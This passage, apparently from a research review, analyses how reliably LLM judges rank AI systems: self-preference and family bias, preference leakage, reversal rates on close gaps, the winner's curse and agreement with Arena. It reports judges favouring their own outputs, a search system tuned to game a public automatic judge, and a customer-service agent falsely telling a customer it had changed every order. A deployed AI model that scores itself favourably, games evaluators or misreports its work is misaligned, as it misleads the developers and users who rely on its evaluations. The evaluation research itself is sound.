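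Here β is how closely the judge's ratings follow people's, γ is self-preference and λ is family preference. Without the human rating, γ would also include any real superiority of the judge's own responses. The strictness term keeps a generally lenient judge from seeming to favour itself.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues illustrate the model with β = 0.8 and γ = 0.25. If people rate two responses 0.5 each, the judge gives 0.65 to the one it wrote and 0.40 to the other. The judge reverses the human order when people rate a rival's response higher than the judge's own, but by less than 0.25/0.8, or about 0.31.

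In the real data, the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured themselves, two older Claude models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B underrated itself. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also favoured their relatives. These estimates depend on the human ratings being good measures of quality, but the ratings were noisy: the annotators' agreement, corrected for chance, averaged only 0.28, where 1 is perfect. With noisy ratings, a regression only partly corrects for real differences in quality, and some of the remaining difference can end up in γ. This would exaggerate the self-preference of the strongest models and understate that of the weakest, which is roughly the pattern in the results.

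In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to control for answer quality. Twenty models answered 100 questions, and two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, marked every answer out of 10. The researchers kept only pairs of answers whose average marks were within 0.25 points. Each judge then compared its own answers with others of supposedly equal quality. Its self-preference was the rate at which it chose its own answer, minus a baseline computed without its answers. Judges first had to show that they could identify the better answer in pairs with a gap of at least 2.5 points, since a model that guesses at random would also appear unbiased.

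More capable models had at least as much self-preference as weaker ones, and often more. Several reliably distinguished good answers from bad ones but still favoured their own. Asking models to compare answers on each quality separately, instead of giving one overall verdict, reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

The weak point is the definition of equal quality. The two models that set the marks differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the threshold for equal quality. When three experts grouped 1,000 responses by quality, with hard cases chosen on purpose, their groups agreed with the automatic classification for 79.8% of pairs. Some of the remaining pairs must contain real differences that a good judge would notice. If a strong model chose the better answer in one of those pairs and that answer was its own, it would be counted as biased.

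Other work has found little or no favouritism. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) examined three models' answers to the same questions. It subtracted the human ratings and then the average opinion of judges from other families, to isolate what a judge adds for models in its own family. None of the three families received a measurable bonus; the largest estimate in either direction was 0.035 standard deviations. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026), models with different trained characters judged stories and favoured their own character or family only slightly. The amount of self-preference depends on the judge and the task, so a developer cannot assume a standard amount and subtract it.

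### Good reasons to prefer oneself

A model that writes the best answers should often choose its own. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used tasks with checkable answers to test how much self-preference is justified in this way. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models on mathematics, factual questions and programming. Models that performed a task better chose their own answers more often, but they also judged more accurately. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer to a mathematics problem that only one of the two models had solved, its answer was correct 97% of the time.

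When the same judge's own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own in 86% of cases in mathematics and 73% on the factual questions. Both sets of figures can be true because a strong model is rarely wrong when a weaker opponent is right.

The second set matters much more when the judge faces an equally accurate model. Each model would then be right on half of the problems that only one of them solves. A judge that always chose its own correct answers, and chose 86% of its wrong ones, would award itself 93 of every 100 such problems, although it solved only 50. The seven opponents in Chen and colleagues' study included several weak models, so the 97% is little reassurance about a contest between two leading ones. However, the study also found that judges favored their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned at length before the verdict, as current models usually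 do.

Some of this behaviour may have nothing to do with authorship, because a judge that cannot solve a problem may also prefer another model's wrong answer to the right one. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared how a judge votes on its own answers with how it votes on another model's. With that baseline, only 51% of the earlier self-preference findings it re-examined remained statistically significant.

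This is a strong objection to calling the judges narcissists, but a weaker defence of their rankings. If a judge prefers wrong answers that resemble its own mistakes, systems that make the same mistakes gain an advantage over systems that make different ones. The bias still depends on the system, although the systems it favours are harder to identify than if the judge favoured only itself.

### Recognition, familiarity and shared training

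There are two leading explanations for why a judge favours its own text when it isn't told who wrote it. One is that it recognises its own writing. In 2024, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* reported that models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 could tell their own outputs from those of other models and people with better-than-chance accuracy. When the researchers trained models to be better or worse at this, the models' self-preference rose or fell in proportion.

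The other explanation is familiarity. A language model assigns high probability to its own output. According to PromptLayer's *Do LLMs Judge Themselves Fairly*, Koki Wataoka and colleagues found that judges gave higher marks to text that was more predictable to them, whether or not they had written it. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) also describes familiarity as a cause of bias beyond shared model family.

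If recognition causes the bias, a developer can largely avoid it by choosing a judge that is not one of the systems being ranked. That won't be enough if the cause is familiarity, because the judge will also favour any other system whose writing is predictable to it, and penalise one that writes unusually, even if people like the result.

Training can make one model's text familiar to another. Developers often train a new model (the student) on text generated by an older one (the teacher), and the student picks up some of the teacher's habits. Li et al. (2026), in *Preference Leakage*, found that judges favour such students when the judge and the teacher are the same model, when one descends from the other, and when both belong to the same family. They consider this harder to detect than earlier biases. A developer can see when a judge and a system have the same maker, which is the level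 at which Han and Kim measured preferences. But companies seldom publish where all their training text came from, so a judge that looks independent may have generated training text for one of the systems it is ranking.

### When the judge and the system do the same job

Search engines are the most extreme case, because ranking results by relevance is almost the same task as judging their relevance. If the ranker and the judge are both language models, the ranker's score measures how much the two models agree. Information-retrieval researchers call this *circularity*.

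Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, tested it on two standard collections of search queries whose results human assessors had already marked. Each system received the same 100 passages from a keyword search and put them in a new order. Seven of the systems were rankers based on language models. Another six, the *oracles*, used the human marks themselves. One oracle sorted the passages perfectly and the rest contained deliberate errors, such as swapping the best passage with the worst. The scores below, for the 2019 collection, run from 0 to 1 and reward placing relevant passages near the top:

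| System | Human assessors | Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect oracle | 0.892 | 0.864 |
| Oracle with best and worst swapped | 0.803 | 0.836 |
| Ranker using Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.747 | 0.947 |
| RankT5, a ranker using Google's T5 | 0.731 | 0.916 |
| Keyword search | 0.506 | 0.712 |

The perfect oracle scored 0.145 higher than the Gemini ranker under the human marks but 0.083 lower under the judge's. The judge lowered the oracle's score by 0.028 and raised the Gemini ranker's by 0.200, a combined shift of 0.228 that reversed even this wide gap. Family preference alone cannot explain the reversal, because the judge raised RankT5's score by nearly as much as the Gemini ranker's.

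The 14 systems, including the keyword search, formed 91 pairs. The judge reversed 42 of them, giving a Kendall's tau of 0.08. In 37 of those reversals, it ranked a system based on a language model above an oracle. It reversed only two of the 28 pairs among the seven rankers and the keyword search, and three of the 15 pairs among the six oracles. Its bias was nearly uniform within each kind of system but very different between the two kinds, so it would have looked quite reliable in a test that included only one kind.

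The same human marks determined both the oracles' order and their scores, an advantage no real product has. A second group of assessors would disagree with some of those marks and lower the oracles' scores too, so part of the 0.145 lead may be an artefact. The experiment is better evidence of how a judge treats an unfamiliar kind of system than of how far it would misrank two commercial search engines.

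Balog and colleagues also tested whether the judge rated text higher because a language model had written it. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite 4,000 passages, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did not rate the rewritten versions as more relevant. The favoured rankers had gained from their choice of passages rather than the wording, so familiar wording does not explain every case of bias, at least when the judge is rating relevance.

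Developers can also exploit the overlap deliberately. Balog and colleagues describe a system entered in a 2024 search competition. Its developers had built it for an automatic judge whose method was public, and it ranked fifth by the automatic scores but 28th by the human ones.

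## The view that rankings hold for wide quality gaps but not for close ones

A 3-point bias in B's favour reverses a true 2-point lead for A but not a 10-point lead. On the intermediate view, whether a biased evaluator can be trusted to rank systems therefore depends on how large the true gap is relative to the spread of the evaluator's system-specific biases. The cancellation view applies when the gap is much larger than that spread, and the reversal view applies when it is smaller.

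### How likely a reversal is

Suppose an evaluator's system-specific biases are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s. The difference between two of them then has a standard deviation of s√2, because the variances add. Once noise has averaged out, the evaluator reverses a true gap of D with probability

Φ(−D / (s√2))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. With s = 3 points, the evaluator reverses a 10-point gap about 1% of the time, a 5-point gap 12% of the time and a 2-point gap 32% of the time. A gap has to be about 7 points, or 2.3 times s, before the risk falls to 5%.

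These figures are illustrative and not fitted to any data. They describe many pairs of systems with the same gap, not repeated tests of one pair, because those tests would keep giving the same order.

An evaluator's biases toward two systems are often not independent. Two versions of one model, for example, share many habits that the evaluator may like or dislike. If the biases toward the two versions have a correlation of r, the standard deviation of the difference between them falls to s√(2(1 − r)). At r = 0.9, the chance of reversing a 2-point gap drops from 32% to 7%. This helps developers who compare versions of their own model, unless they are testing a change that the evaluator reacts to, such as a switch to longer answers.

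Biases can also be much larger than expected under a normal distribution. In the search experiment by Balog and colleagues, the judge treated two kinds of system so differently that it reversed one of the widest quality gaps in the study.

### Twenty-five customer-service agents

In *GAUGE* (2026), Bodhwani, Tran and Wei of Amazon tested a common way of choosing which customer-service agent to release. A simulated user talks to each agent, an LLM judge scores the conversations, and the developer picks the agent with the higher average score. They compared 25 configurations of 13 models from six providers, with most models run at two temperatures (temperature controls how random a model's output is). The agents handled retail and airline tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, in about 3,700 conversations.

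Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the customer. The main judge, Claude Opus 4.8, received the conversation, the customer's goal and the agent's actions. It scored each conversation from 1 to 7, giving priority to whether the agent had followed company policy and resolved the task. The reference was whether the agent had completed the task, which a program determined almost entirely by checking the database and the agent's actions. Success rates ranged from 28% to 87%.

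Over all 25 agents, the Spearman correlation between the judge's ranking and the ranking by success rate was 0.94. Nearly all the errors fell on near-equal pairs, which in this study are agents whose success rates differ by less than 10 percentage points:

| Gap in success rate | Pairs | Reversed by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 points | 87 | 27 (31%) |
| 10 points or more | 211 | 2 (0.9%) |
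| All pairs, without two exact ties | 298 | 29 (9.7%) |

The 95% interval for the 31% reversal rate is wide, from 11.6% to 50.0%, because the agents came from only 13 models. But even the lower end is about 13 times the rate for wide pairs. The pattern also holds at other cut-offs, with the judge reversing 45% of pairs less than 5 points apart and 26% of those less than 15 points apart. GPT-5.5 did worse as a judge, reversing 39% of the near-equal pairs and 7.6% of the wide ones.

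When the judge reversed the measured order of two agents in this study, it may still have preferred the better one. The strongest agents' success rates have standard errors of about 3 points. If those errors are independent, an agent with a measured lead of 5 points has roughly a 12% chance of actually being worse. The judge scored the same conversations that determined the success rates, so a reversal means that the two measures disagreed about those conversations. With more conversations, the agent that the judge preferred might have had the higher success rate.

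Bodhwani and colleagues argue that noise in the reference cannot explain the 31%, because different evaluators reversed different pairs. Of the 60 near-equal pairs that at least one of five scoring methods reversed, all five reversed only 4. But when a four-judge average also reversed 27 of the 87 pairs, they explained its failure by saying that the judges reverse the same pairs. The evidence that near-equal pairs are much harder is strong, but it is less clear how much of the error comes from bias that the judges share.

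The researchers also reran the whole comparison with GPT-5.4 as the customer. The correlation was 0.93, so the overall order did not depend on a Claude model playing the customer. In a smaller test with matched tasks, the average success rate was 32% with Claude as the customer and 21% with GPT-5.4. The simulated user again changed the level of the scores far more than the order.

The Claude Opus 4.8 judge scored agents higher than the GPT-5.5 judge did, and the difference was 0.75 points larger for Claude agents than for the others. Bodhwani and colleagues interpret this as Claude favouring its own family. But the result would be the same if GPT-5.5 were unusually harsh on Claude agents, and two judges are too few to tell which explanation is right. The two judges' overall rankings had a correlation of 0.92, but they disagreed about the leaders. The Claude judge ranked the most successful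 agent, Claude Opus 4.6 at temperature 0.7, fourth, while the GPT judge ranked it ninth.

### What a correlation of 0.94 leaves open

The judge reversed 29 of 298 pairs, almost one in ten, even though Spearman's rho was 0.94. Most of the reversals moved agents by only a few places, which hardly lowers rho. Kendall's tau is only (269 − 29)/298 = 0.81.

The eleven agents with the highest success rates were also the judge's top eleven, and both rankings put the same four agents next and the same ten at the bottom. The judge therefore ordered every pair of agents from different groups correctly, but it reversed about 18 of the 55 pairs within the top eleven, or roughly a third.

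An evaluator that put every agent in the right group but ordered each group at random would still have an average rho of about 0.85 over the 25 agents. Most of the 0.94 therefore comes from separating strong agents from weak ones, which a developer choosing between two strong agents can already do. Within the top eleven, the four judges' correlations with the success ranking were between 0.25 and 0.51, too low to be statistically significant with so few agents.

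The simple model leads to the same conclusion. If true quality has a standard deviation of σ across the systems, the ordinary correlation between quality and the evaluator's scores is

σ / √(σ² + s²)

With s = 3, the correlation is 0.96 for a broad mix of systems (σ = 10) but only 0.55 for a shortlist (σ = 2), even though the evaluator is equally biased in both cases. A published correlation is therefore informative about a new comparison only if the new systems are about as spread out in quality as those in the study.

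Researchers who evaluate text summaries ran into this problem before LLM judges existed. Their standard automatic measure, ROUGE, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with one written by a person. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) found that the reported improvement of a new system over earlier ones was typically about 0.5 ROUGE points, but studies of ROUGE's reliability had included systems many points apart. For pairs within 0.5 points of each other, the best estimate of ROUGE's correlation with human judgement was close to zero.

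*Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared LLM judges' rankings of 18 models with the ranking from Arena's votes. The best judges had Spearman correlations above 0.9. Gao and colleagues then calculated Kendall's tau for progressively closer pairs of models. With GPT-4o as the judge, tau fell by about 0.25 as the gap narrowed to around 40 Arena points, at which the stronger model wins 56% of votes. The analysis excluded pairs whose Arena confidence intervals overlapped, so noise in the human ranking is unlikely to explain the drop.

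Newer evaluators can distinguish systems that are closer in quality. Arena reports that its AutoEval service picks the better system over 90% of the time when the gap is more than 10 points.

The pattern also appears outside simulated evaluators. *RehearsalBench* (2026), which tests how well models predict the effects of changes to a company, ranked 12 models in nearly the same order as their forecasts of real changes did, with a correlation of 0.92 and 89% of pairs in the correct order. The model whose rank differed most was second on the benchmark and fifth on the real changes, where it was in a group of five models with almost identical scores.

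### Evaluators that fail on wide gaps

Whether a quality gap counts as wide depends on the evaluator's biases. In the study by Han and Kim, voters clearly preferred one system in 23 of the pairs. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each agreed with the voters on 22 of them. GPT-6 Luna reached a statistically significant verdict on only 14 and agreed with the voters on 7 of those, no better than chance.

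More verdicts would not necessarily have helped. Han and Kim tested whether up to 100 verdicts per pair would reliably reproduce the voters' choice. Claude Sonnet 5.5 failed on 26% of the pairs, Claude Opus 5.5 on 35% and Luna on 70%. The two larger Claude models' disagreements with the voters may have been justified, but the cheaper Haiku would have predicted the votes better.

An evaluator can also measure something other than what the developer cares about. Bodhwani and colleagues asked three people to read 150 of the conversations, without seeing the agents' actions in the database, and rate them as a customer might. The raters largely agreed with one another. They were satisfied with 40 conversations (rated at least 5 out of 7), but the agent had failed the task in 23 of those, or 57.5%. The failure rate in the whole sample was 57.3%, so the raters' satisfaction did not help predict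 whether the agent had succeeded.

In one conversation, a customer asked an agent to change the T-shirts in all his pending orders. The agent said it had done so but left one order unchanged, and the raters still gave it 5.5 out of 7. Ratings of clarity, politeness, helpfulness and willingness to return matched task success no more closely than satisfaction ratings did.

The 57.5% is based on only 40 satisfied ratings, so its margin of error is about 15 points. The sample also came from versions of a single model, some of which the researchers had deliberately impaired, for example by cutting conversations off after a few steps. The raters were readers rather than customers, and a real customer would eventually notice that an order had not changed and might then be much less satisfied.

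A check on different material gave a milder result. Of 31 mathematics tutoring sessions that people had rated at least 8 out of 10, 12 had ended with a wrong answer. In one session rated 10 out of 10, the tutor correctly worked out that each of 11 players made 30 passes, then congratulated the student on a total of 165 instead of 330.

A judge that closely imitates satisfied readers can still misrank agents that differ widely in quality. Two LLM judges that scored only how the conversation felt had correlations of about 0.84 with the human ratings. But when Bodhwani and colleagues used satisfaction scores of this kind to rank the 25 agents, the scores put 10% of the pairs with wide quality gaps in the wrong order, compared with 0.9% for the judge that saw the agents' actions. On near-equal pairs, both had error rates of about 30%.

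The satisfaction scores could not identify which individual conversations had succeeded, but they still correctly ordered nine in ten pairs of agents with wide quality gaps. Agents that complete many more tasks also tend to be more pleasant to deal with, so satisfaction is enough to tell a good agent from a bad one. But this gives a developer no reason to trust satisfaction when two agents are equally pleasant.

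### Do errors on close pairs matter?

Developers usually compare systems of similar quality, such as a new version and the one it would replace, or a few leading models. Among the top half of the agents in *GAUGE*, 55% of pairs were near-equal. If evaluators fail on close pairs, they can't be relied on for most of the decisions people use them to make.

One reply is that these errors do little damage to a ranking. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) bases this argument on the Bradley-Terry model. If A beats B 52% of the time, a win for B is nearly as likely as a win for A and hardly changes the estimate of their strengths. If A wins 95% of the time, a win for B is unexpected, and a flipped verdict matters about 37 times as much on the model's log-odds scale.

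A test of this view used simulated judges that all agreed with people on exactly 60% of comparisons and differed only in which comparisons they got wrong. Judges that erred mostly on pairs close in quality recovered the human ranking much better than judges that erred mostly on pairs far apart.

Brocai and Becker also had six small language models compare school texts for readability and student essays for quality, showing each pair in both orders. The verdicts that changed with the order were mostly on close pairs. On the readability task, GPT-5.4 mini gave the same verdict in both orders for 66% of the closest quarter of pairs and 96% of the most distant quarter. Gemma 3 4B was far less consistent, at 9% and 46%. Yet its final ranking correlated at 0.68 with the teachers' ranking, almost the same as GPT-5.4 nano's 0.69, although nano was consistent on 78% of all pairs.

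This is a good reason not to reject a judge merely because it is inconsistent on close pairs, but a weaker reason to use one to choose between two similar AI systems. Random inconsistency averages out over many comparisons, but a bias for or against a particular system does not. The experiment also ranked 200 texts in each collection, ranging from poor to good, so confusing two neighbours hardly affects the whole order. Brocai and Becker expect close pairs to matter more on leaderboards of top models.

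The other reply concerns the cost of a wrong choice. Someone who picks the worse of two systems that are 2 points apart loses only 2 points. In the simple model, the average loss is the gap multiplied by the chance of a reversal. With s = 3:

| True gap | Chance of reversal | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 41% | 0.4 points |
| 2 points | 32% | 0.6 points |
| 3 points | 24% | 0.7 points |
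| 5 points | 12% | 0.6 points |
| 10 points | 1% | 0.1 points |

The average loss is greatest when the gap is about the same size as s, and it never exceeds 0.24 × s. An evaluator with modest biases therefore can't do much harm in a single decision. In *GAUGE*, for example, the main judge ranked GPT-5.5 first, although it completed 84% of its tasks and the most successful agent completed 87%.

But a small loss also means that the evaluator contributed little. For a 2-point gap, tossing a coin would lose 1 point on average, so using the judge saves less than half a point. Small losses can add up, too. A judge that favours long answers will do so at every release, and a developer who follows it will keep moving towards longer answers. For an agent that handles a million conversations a year, a 2-point drop in success means 20,000 more failures.

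A judge can also rank a close pair correctly because its biases towards the two models cancel. Fiedler compared two models on law and engineering questions, where the true gaps were 2.6 and 1.2 points. The biases sometimes cancelled in such comparisons, which made the result look more reliable than it was. On the law questions, one judge's biases did not cancel enough, and the estimated gap had the wrong sign.

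Before testing a change on real users, a developer has only the evaluator's estimate of the quality gap. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) therefore asks how often a change that improves evaluation results by a given amount has no benefit for real users or makes the product worse for them. He proposes estimating this risk from past changes that a company both evaluated offline and tried in an A/B test, which gives the old and new versions to random groups of users. The developer then releases a change if the risk is low enough, drops it if a benefit is unlikely, and runs an A/B test otherwise.

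In Schultzberg's illustration, which uses invented figures, a 1-point improvement in the evaluation leaves about a 33% risk that users do not benefit, and a 4-point improvement leaves about a 4% risk. A company would need to replace these figures with ones from its own history. The study's only real data, 183 past experiments from the Upworthy Research Archive, showed such a weak relationship between evaluation and outcome that the rule required an A/B test for every change.

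### Picking the best of many candidates

Comparing many similar candidates creates a further problem. Suppose a developer trains ten equally good versions of a system, and the evaluator's bias towards each is drawn independently from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 points. The version with the most favourable bias will score highest. The highest of ten such draws averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner will appear, on average, about 4.6 points better than the average version.

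Choosing the top-scoring candidate does no harm, since the candidates are equal, but the reported improvement is false. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*, and it gets worse with more candidates. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives the average maximum as 1.03 standard deviations for 4 candidates and 1.77 for 16.

If the candidates do differ, part of the winner's lead is real. Under the same assumptions, the real share is σ² / (σ² + s²), the same ratio as Anand's limit on a judge's reliability. For ten candidates with σ = 2 and s = 3, the winner scores about 5.6 points above the average, and about 1.7 of those points are real.

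Hu and Tang measured the effect in systems that rewrite their own instructions and keep a new version if it scores better on a small set of tasks. After many rounds with 16 tasks, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than the system's accuracy on tasks it had not used for selection. With 256 tasks, it was 1 to 5 points higher. These tasks had answer keys, so the overstatement came from luck in the choice of tasks.

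If a developer picks a winner on one set of prompts and confirms it on another with the same judge, the second test corrects for luck but not for the judge's bias. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) proves a similar point about statistical models that companies use to choose the best treatment or price. In its example, the data come from a randomised experiment and the analyst checks the choice on separate data, but none of the predicted benefit is real because the model has the wrong form.

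People, or a judge that played no part in the selection, can rescore both the winner and the version it would replace. This avoids the inflation except where the new evaluator shares the old one's biases.

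## Do LLM judges reproduce human-preference leaderboards?

Arena's votes let researchers test the three views by comparing LLM judges' rankings with the voters'. In 2024 the best judges came close to the voters' order. In ranking newer models, most off-the-shelf judges have done worse, though a few still do very well. A model that Arena trained on its own votes has the closest reported match so far.

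### A high correlation with few confident comparisons

LMSYS, the research group that started Arena, released a benchmark called Arena-Hard in 2024. It consists of 500 difficult requests from Arena's users. A judge, originally GPT-4 Turbo, compares each system's answer with one from a fixed baseline model, GPT-4-0314, in both orders and on a five-step scale. In LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, the group compared Arena-Hard with the older MT-bench on 20 leading models:

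| | MT-bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation with Arena | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Pairs of models separated with 95% confidence | 22.6% | 87.4% |
| Agreement with Arena on confident results | 26.1% | 89.1% |

The correlations are almost the same, but MT-bench could separate only 43 of the 190 pairs of models. For the other 147, the confidence intervals of the two scores overlapped. The agreement score in the last row covers the pairs that Arena's votes separate. A benchmark gains a point for each of these pairs it separates in the same order as the votes, loses a point for each it separates in the opposite order, and gets nothing for each it cannot separate. MT-bench's low score came almost entirely from pairs it could not separate. Its average scores were in nearly the right order, but with 160 graded answers per model, a new set of questions could easily have changed that order.

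Arena-Hard's good result also depended on the judge. When Claude 3 Opus replaced GPT-4 Turbo, the correlation fell from 0.94 to 0.77 and the agreement score from 89.1% to 66.7%. Claude still separated 83.7% of pairs, which suggests that most of the loss came from pairs it separated with confidence but ranked in the wrong order. Claude generally gave higher scores, but the change varied by model. The three Claude 3 models gained 11 to 17 points, and two small open models, Yi-34B and Starling, gained more than 20. GPT-4-0613 lost 7 points and dropped below GPT-3.5, which it had led by 13 points under GPT-4 Turbo.

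High correlations were still common a year later. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) ranked 23 models and compared the results with Arena's style-adjusted ranking. Arena-Hard had a Spearman correlation of 0.91 with that ranking, which fell to 0.88 when Arena-Hard's own scores were also adjusted for style.

### What the better judges have in common

Gera and colleagues tried 48 judges on the Arena-Hard prompts. Forty of these came from using ten language models in each of the four formats described earlier. The other eight were *reward models*, which developers train to give each response a single score that predicts human preference. The reference ranking came from about 300,000 Arena votes on difficult English requests and covered 59 of the 63 systems.

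The best judge, Qwen2.5 72B with five verbal labels, reached a Kendall's tau of 0.83 and reversed about one pair of systems in twelve. The median judge had a tau of 0.73 and reversed about 13% of pairs. Mistral Large had the worst tau, 0.37, when Gera and colleagues used its probability of answering "yes" as the score, but it reached 0.81 with the five labels. Larger judges were not always better, since a reward model with 8 billion parameters did as well as GPT-4o.

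Two properties helped predict how well a judge ranked systems. The first is *decisiveness*, or how much a judge exaggerates differences that people see. Gera and colleagues plotted each judge's win rates against the human ones and fitted a curve with a single parameter, α. At α = 1 the win rates match, and higher values mean more exaggeration. The best judge had an α of 4.76. If people prefer system A to system B in 60% of comparisons, its curve predicts that the judge will prefer A in about 73%. The curve always passes through 50%, so decisiveness by itself cannot change which of two systems is preferred.

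Judges may be more decisive because each applies one taste throughout, while voters' different tastes pull the systems' overall win rates towards 50%. Another possible explanation is that judges use shortcuts to recognise strong systems. Gera and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right.

The second property is the spread of a judge's system-specific biases. To measure it, Gera and colleagues averaged the judge's win-rate error for each system, removed the effect of decisiveness, and took the standard deviation across systems. This spread ranged from 6 to 14 percentage points and was about 8 for the best-ranking judges. With biases of that size, under the simple model in the previous section, two systems must be nearly 19 points apart on the judge's scale before the risk of a reversal falls to 5%. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because some of the measured spread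 is noise from including pairs of systems with as few as ten votes.

Judges with less bias ranked systems better (bias had a correlation of −0.56 with tau), and so did more decisive judges (0.55). A decisive judge exaggerates the true gaps between systems, so its biases are less likely to reverse them. Low bias alone is not enough. Llama 3.1 8B, scored by its probability of answering "yes", had the smallest spread in bias of all 48 judges, but it also shrank the gaps between systems, and its tau was only 0.74.

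Many judges had the same biases. Most judges overrated Athene-70B, often ranking it first. GPT-4-0613 was 27th in the human ranking but had a median rank of 38th among the judges. Averaging the judges' rankings would therefore have left both systems in the wrong place.

### Prompts, formats and aggregation

Gao and colleagues studied four choices that earlier benchmarks had bundled together: the prompts, the judge, the format of its verdicts, and the method of turning verdicts into a ranking. They tested 12 judges on 18 systems. These are the Spearman correlations with Arena for two of the judges on the Arena-Hard prompts:

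| Format | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Score for each response, mean | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Score for each response, median | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| Better of two, all pairs of systems | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Better of two, against one baseline system | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Five-step comparison, all pairs of systems | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Five-step comparison, against one baseline system | 0.81 | 0.92 |

GPT-4o ranked the systems well in every format, while Llama's result depended heavily on the question. Smaller models tended to give most responses nearly the same score, so the averages barely differed between systems. Comparing the scores prompt by prompt preserves small differences that averaging loses. On prompts from AlpacaEval, another benchmark, this change alone raised Llama's correlation from 0.56 to 0.88.

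Gera and colleagues found that judges generally ranked systems better by scoring single responses than by comparing them, which seems to contradict the table. The table also helps explain the difference, because their comparisons used five steps and one baseline, the weakest comparison format for Llama here. Their finding is a reason to avoid that format with weaker judges, but it provides little evidence about simply asking which of two responses is better.

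Comparing every pair of 18 systems in both orders takes 17 times as many verdicts as scoring each response once. For developers who cannot collect that many, Gao and colleagues recommend using more prompts and making fewer comparisons on each.

The judge made the largest difference. When judges simply chose between two responses to Arena-Hard prompts, the correlations with Arena ranged from 0.28 for the weakest judge to 0.94 for GPT-4o. The prompts also mattered, as GPT-4o's average scores had a correlation of 0.85 with Arena on AlpacaEval's prompts and 0.96 on Arena-Hard's. Arena-Hard's prompts did worse in some cases, although Gao and colleagues conclude that they always work better. When Llama scored single responses and Gao and colleagues combined the scores with a Bradley-Terry model, the correlation was 0.88 on AlpacaEval and 0.72 on Arena-Hard.

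A developer who picks the judge with the most accurate verdicts may not get the best one for ranking systems. Gera and colleagues found that the leaders on RewardBench, a test of verdicts on pairs of responses, did not always rank systems best. That comparison is imperfect because the prompts and instructions differed, and some reward models may have been tuned to do well on RewardBench. Gao and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by measuring both abilities with the same responses and human judgements, and the order of the judges still differed substantially between the two.

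### Lower agreement on newer models

The 2024 leaderboards mixed GPT-4 with much weaker chatbots. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 newer models, including o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick. Five open-weight judges compared every pair of models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard's second version. The tau between their rankings and Arena's was only 0.33 to 0.51, so even the best judge ranked about a quarter of the model pairs in the opposite order from Arena.

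More prompts would probably not have helped. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, average agreement with Arena was about the same with 50 prompts as with 750. A mismatch between the prompts and the reference ranking may account for part of the gap. Two-thirds of the benchmark's prompts are difficult technical requests and the rest are creative writing, but the human ranking covered everything people ask on Arena. A model unusually good at programming could therefore deserve a higher rank on the benchmark than on Arena.

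Most benchmarks of this kind save money by comparing every system with a single baseline. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that the choice of baseline mattered about as much as the choice of judge. With DeepSeek-V3 judging, tau was 0.58 when the baseline was Qwen3 32B and 0.32 when it was o3. Tau was lower with o3 because o3 was the strongest model in the set and beat all the others on about 500 of the 750 prompts. When two systems both lose to the baseline, the result does not show which is better. A mid-ranked baseline wins some comparisons and loses others, so it separates more systems.

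This experiment also shows that a judge can be consistent with itself while disagreeing with people. DeepSeek-V3's rankings with the 22 baselines had an average tau of 0.90 with its own ranking from all pairs, but only 0.48 with Arena's ranking.

Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeArena*, found somewhat higher agreement on another set of strong models. They tested ten judge set-ups on 100 English prompts, using the 20 models with the most votes in a public release of Arena data. Nine set-ups had Spearman correlations between 0.67 and 0.78. The tenth, a judge fine-tuned specifically to compare responses, reached only 0.48. Lushtaku and colleagues attribute the lower correlations to the choice of models, which were stronger and closer together than those in earlier studies.

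That explanation fits the view that rankings hold only across wide gaps, but the estimates are very uncertain. The 95% interval for Gemini 3.1 Flash, for example, ran from 0.37 to 0.91. The ten judges' intervals overlap too much to tell which judge is best.

Every judge had low agreement with the human votes on individual comparisons, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.08 and 0.17. When the researchers re-annotated 200 prompts, their kappa was not much higher, at 0.2. A judge can therefore disagree with many individual votes without having worse judgement than another person.

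Lushtaku and colleagues also used a judge to estimate the models' scores on Arena's scale. With 2,000 comparisons, the estimates were off by 54 points on average. Some of this error is sampling noise, but 54 points is three times the 18-point gap between first and second place on Arena in October 2026.

### Five judges on the voters' own comparisons

Han and Kim gave their judges the same pairs of responses that the voters had seen. They used 4,000 comparisons of nine systems, collected on Arena between April and July 2025, each with one human vote. The judges did not see the systems' names, and they compared each pair in both orders.

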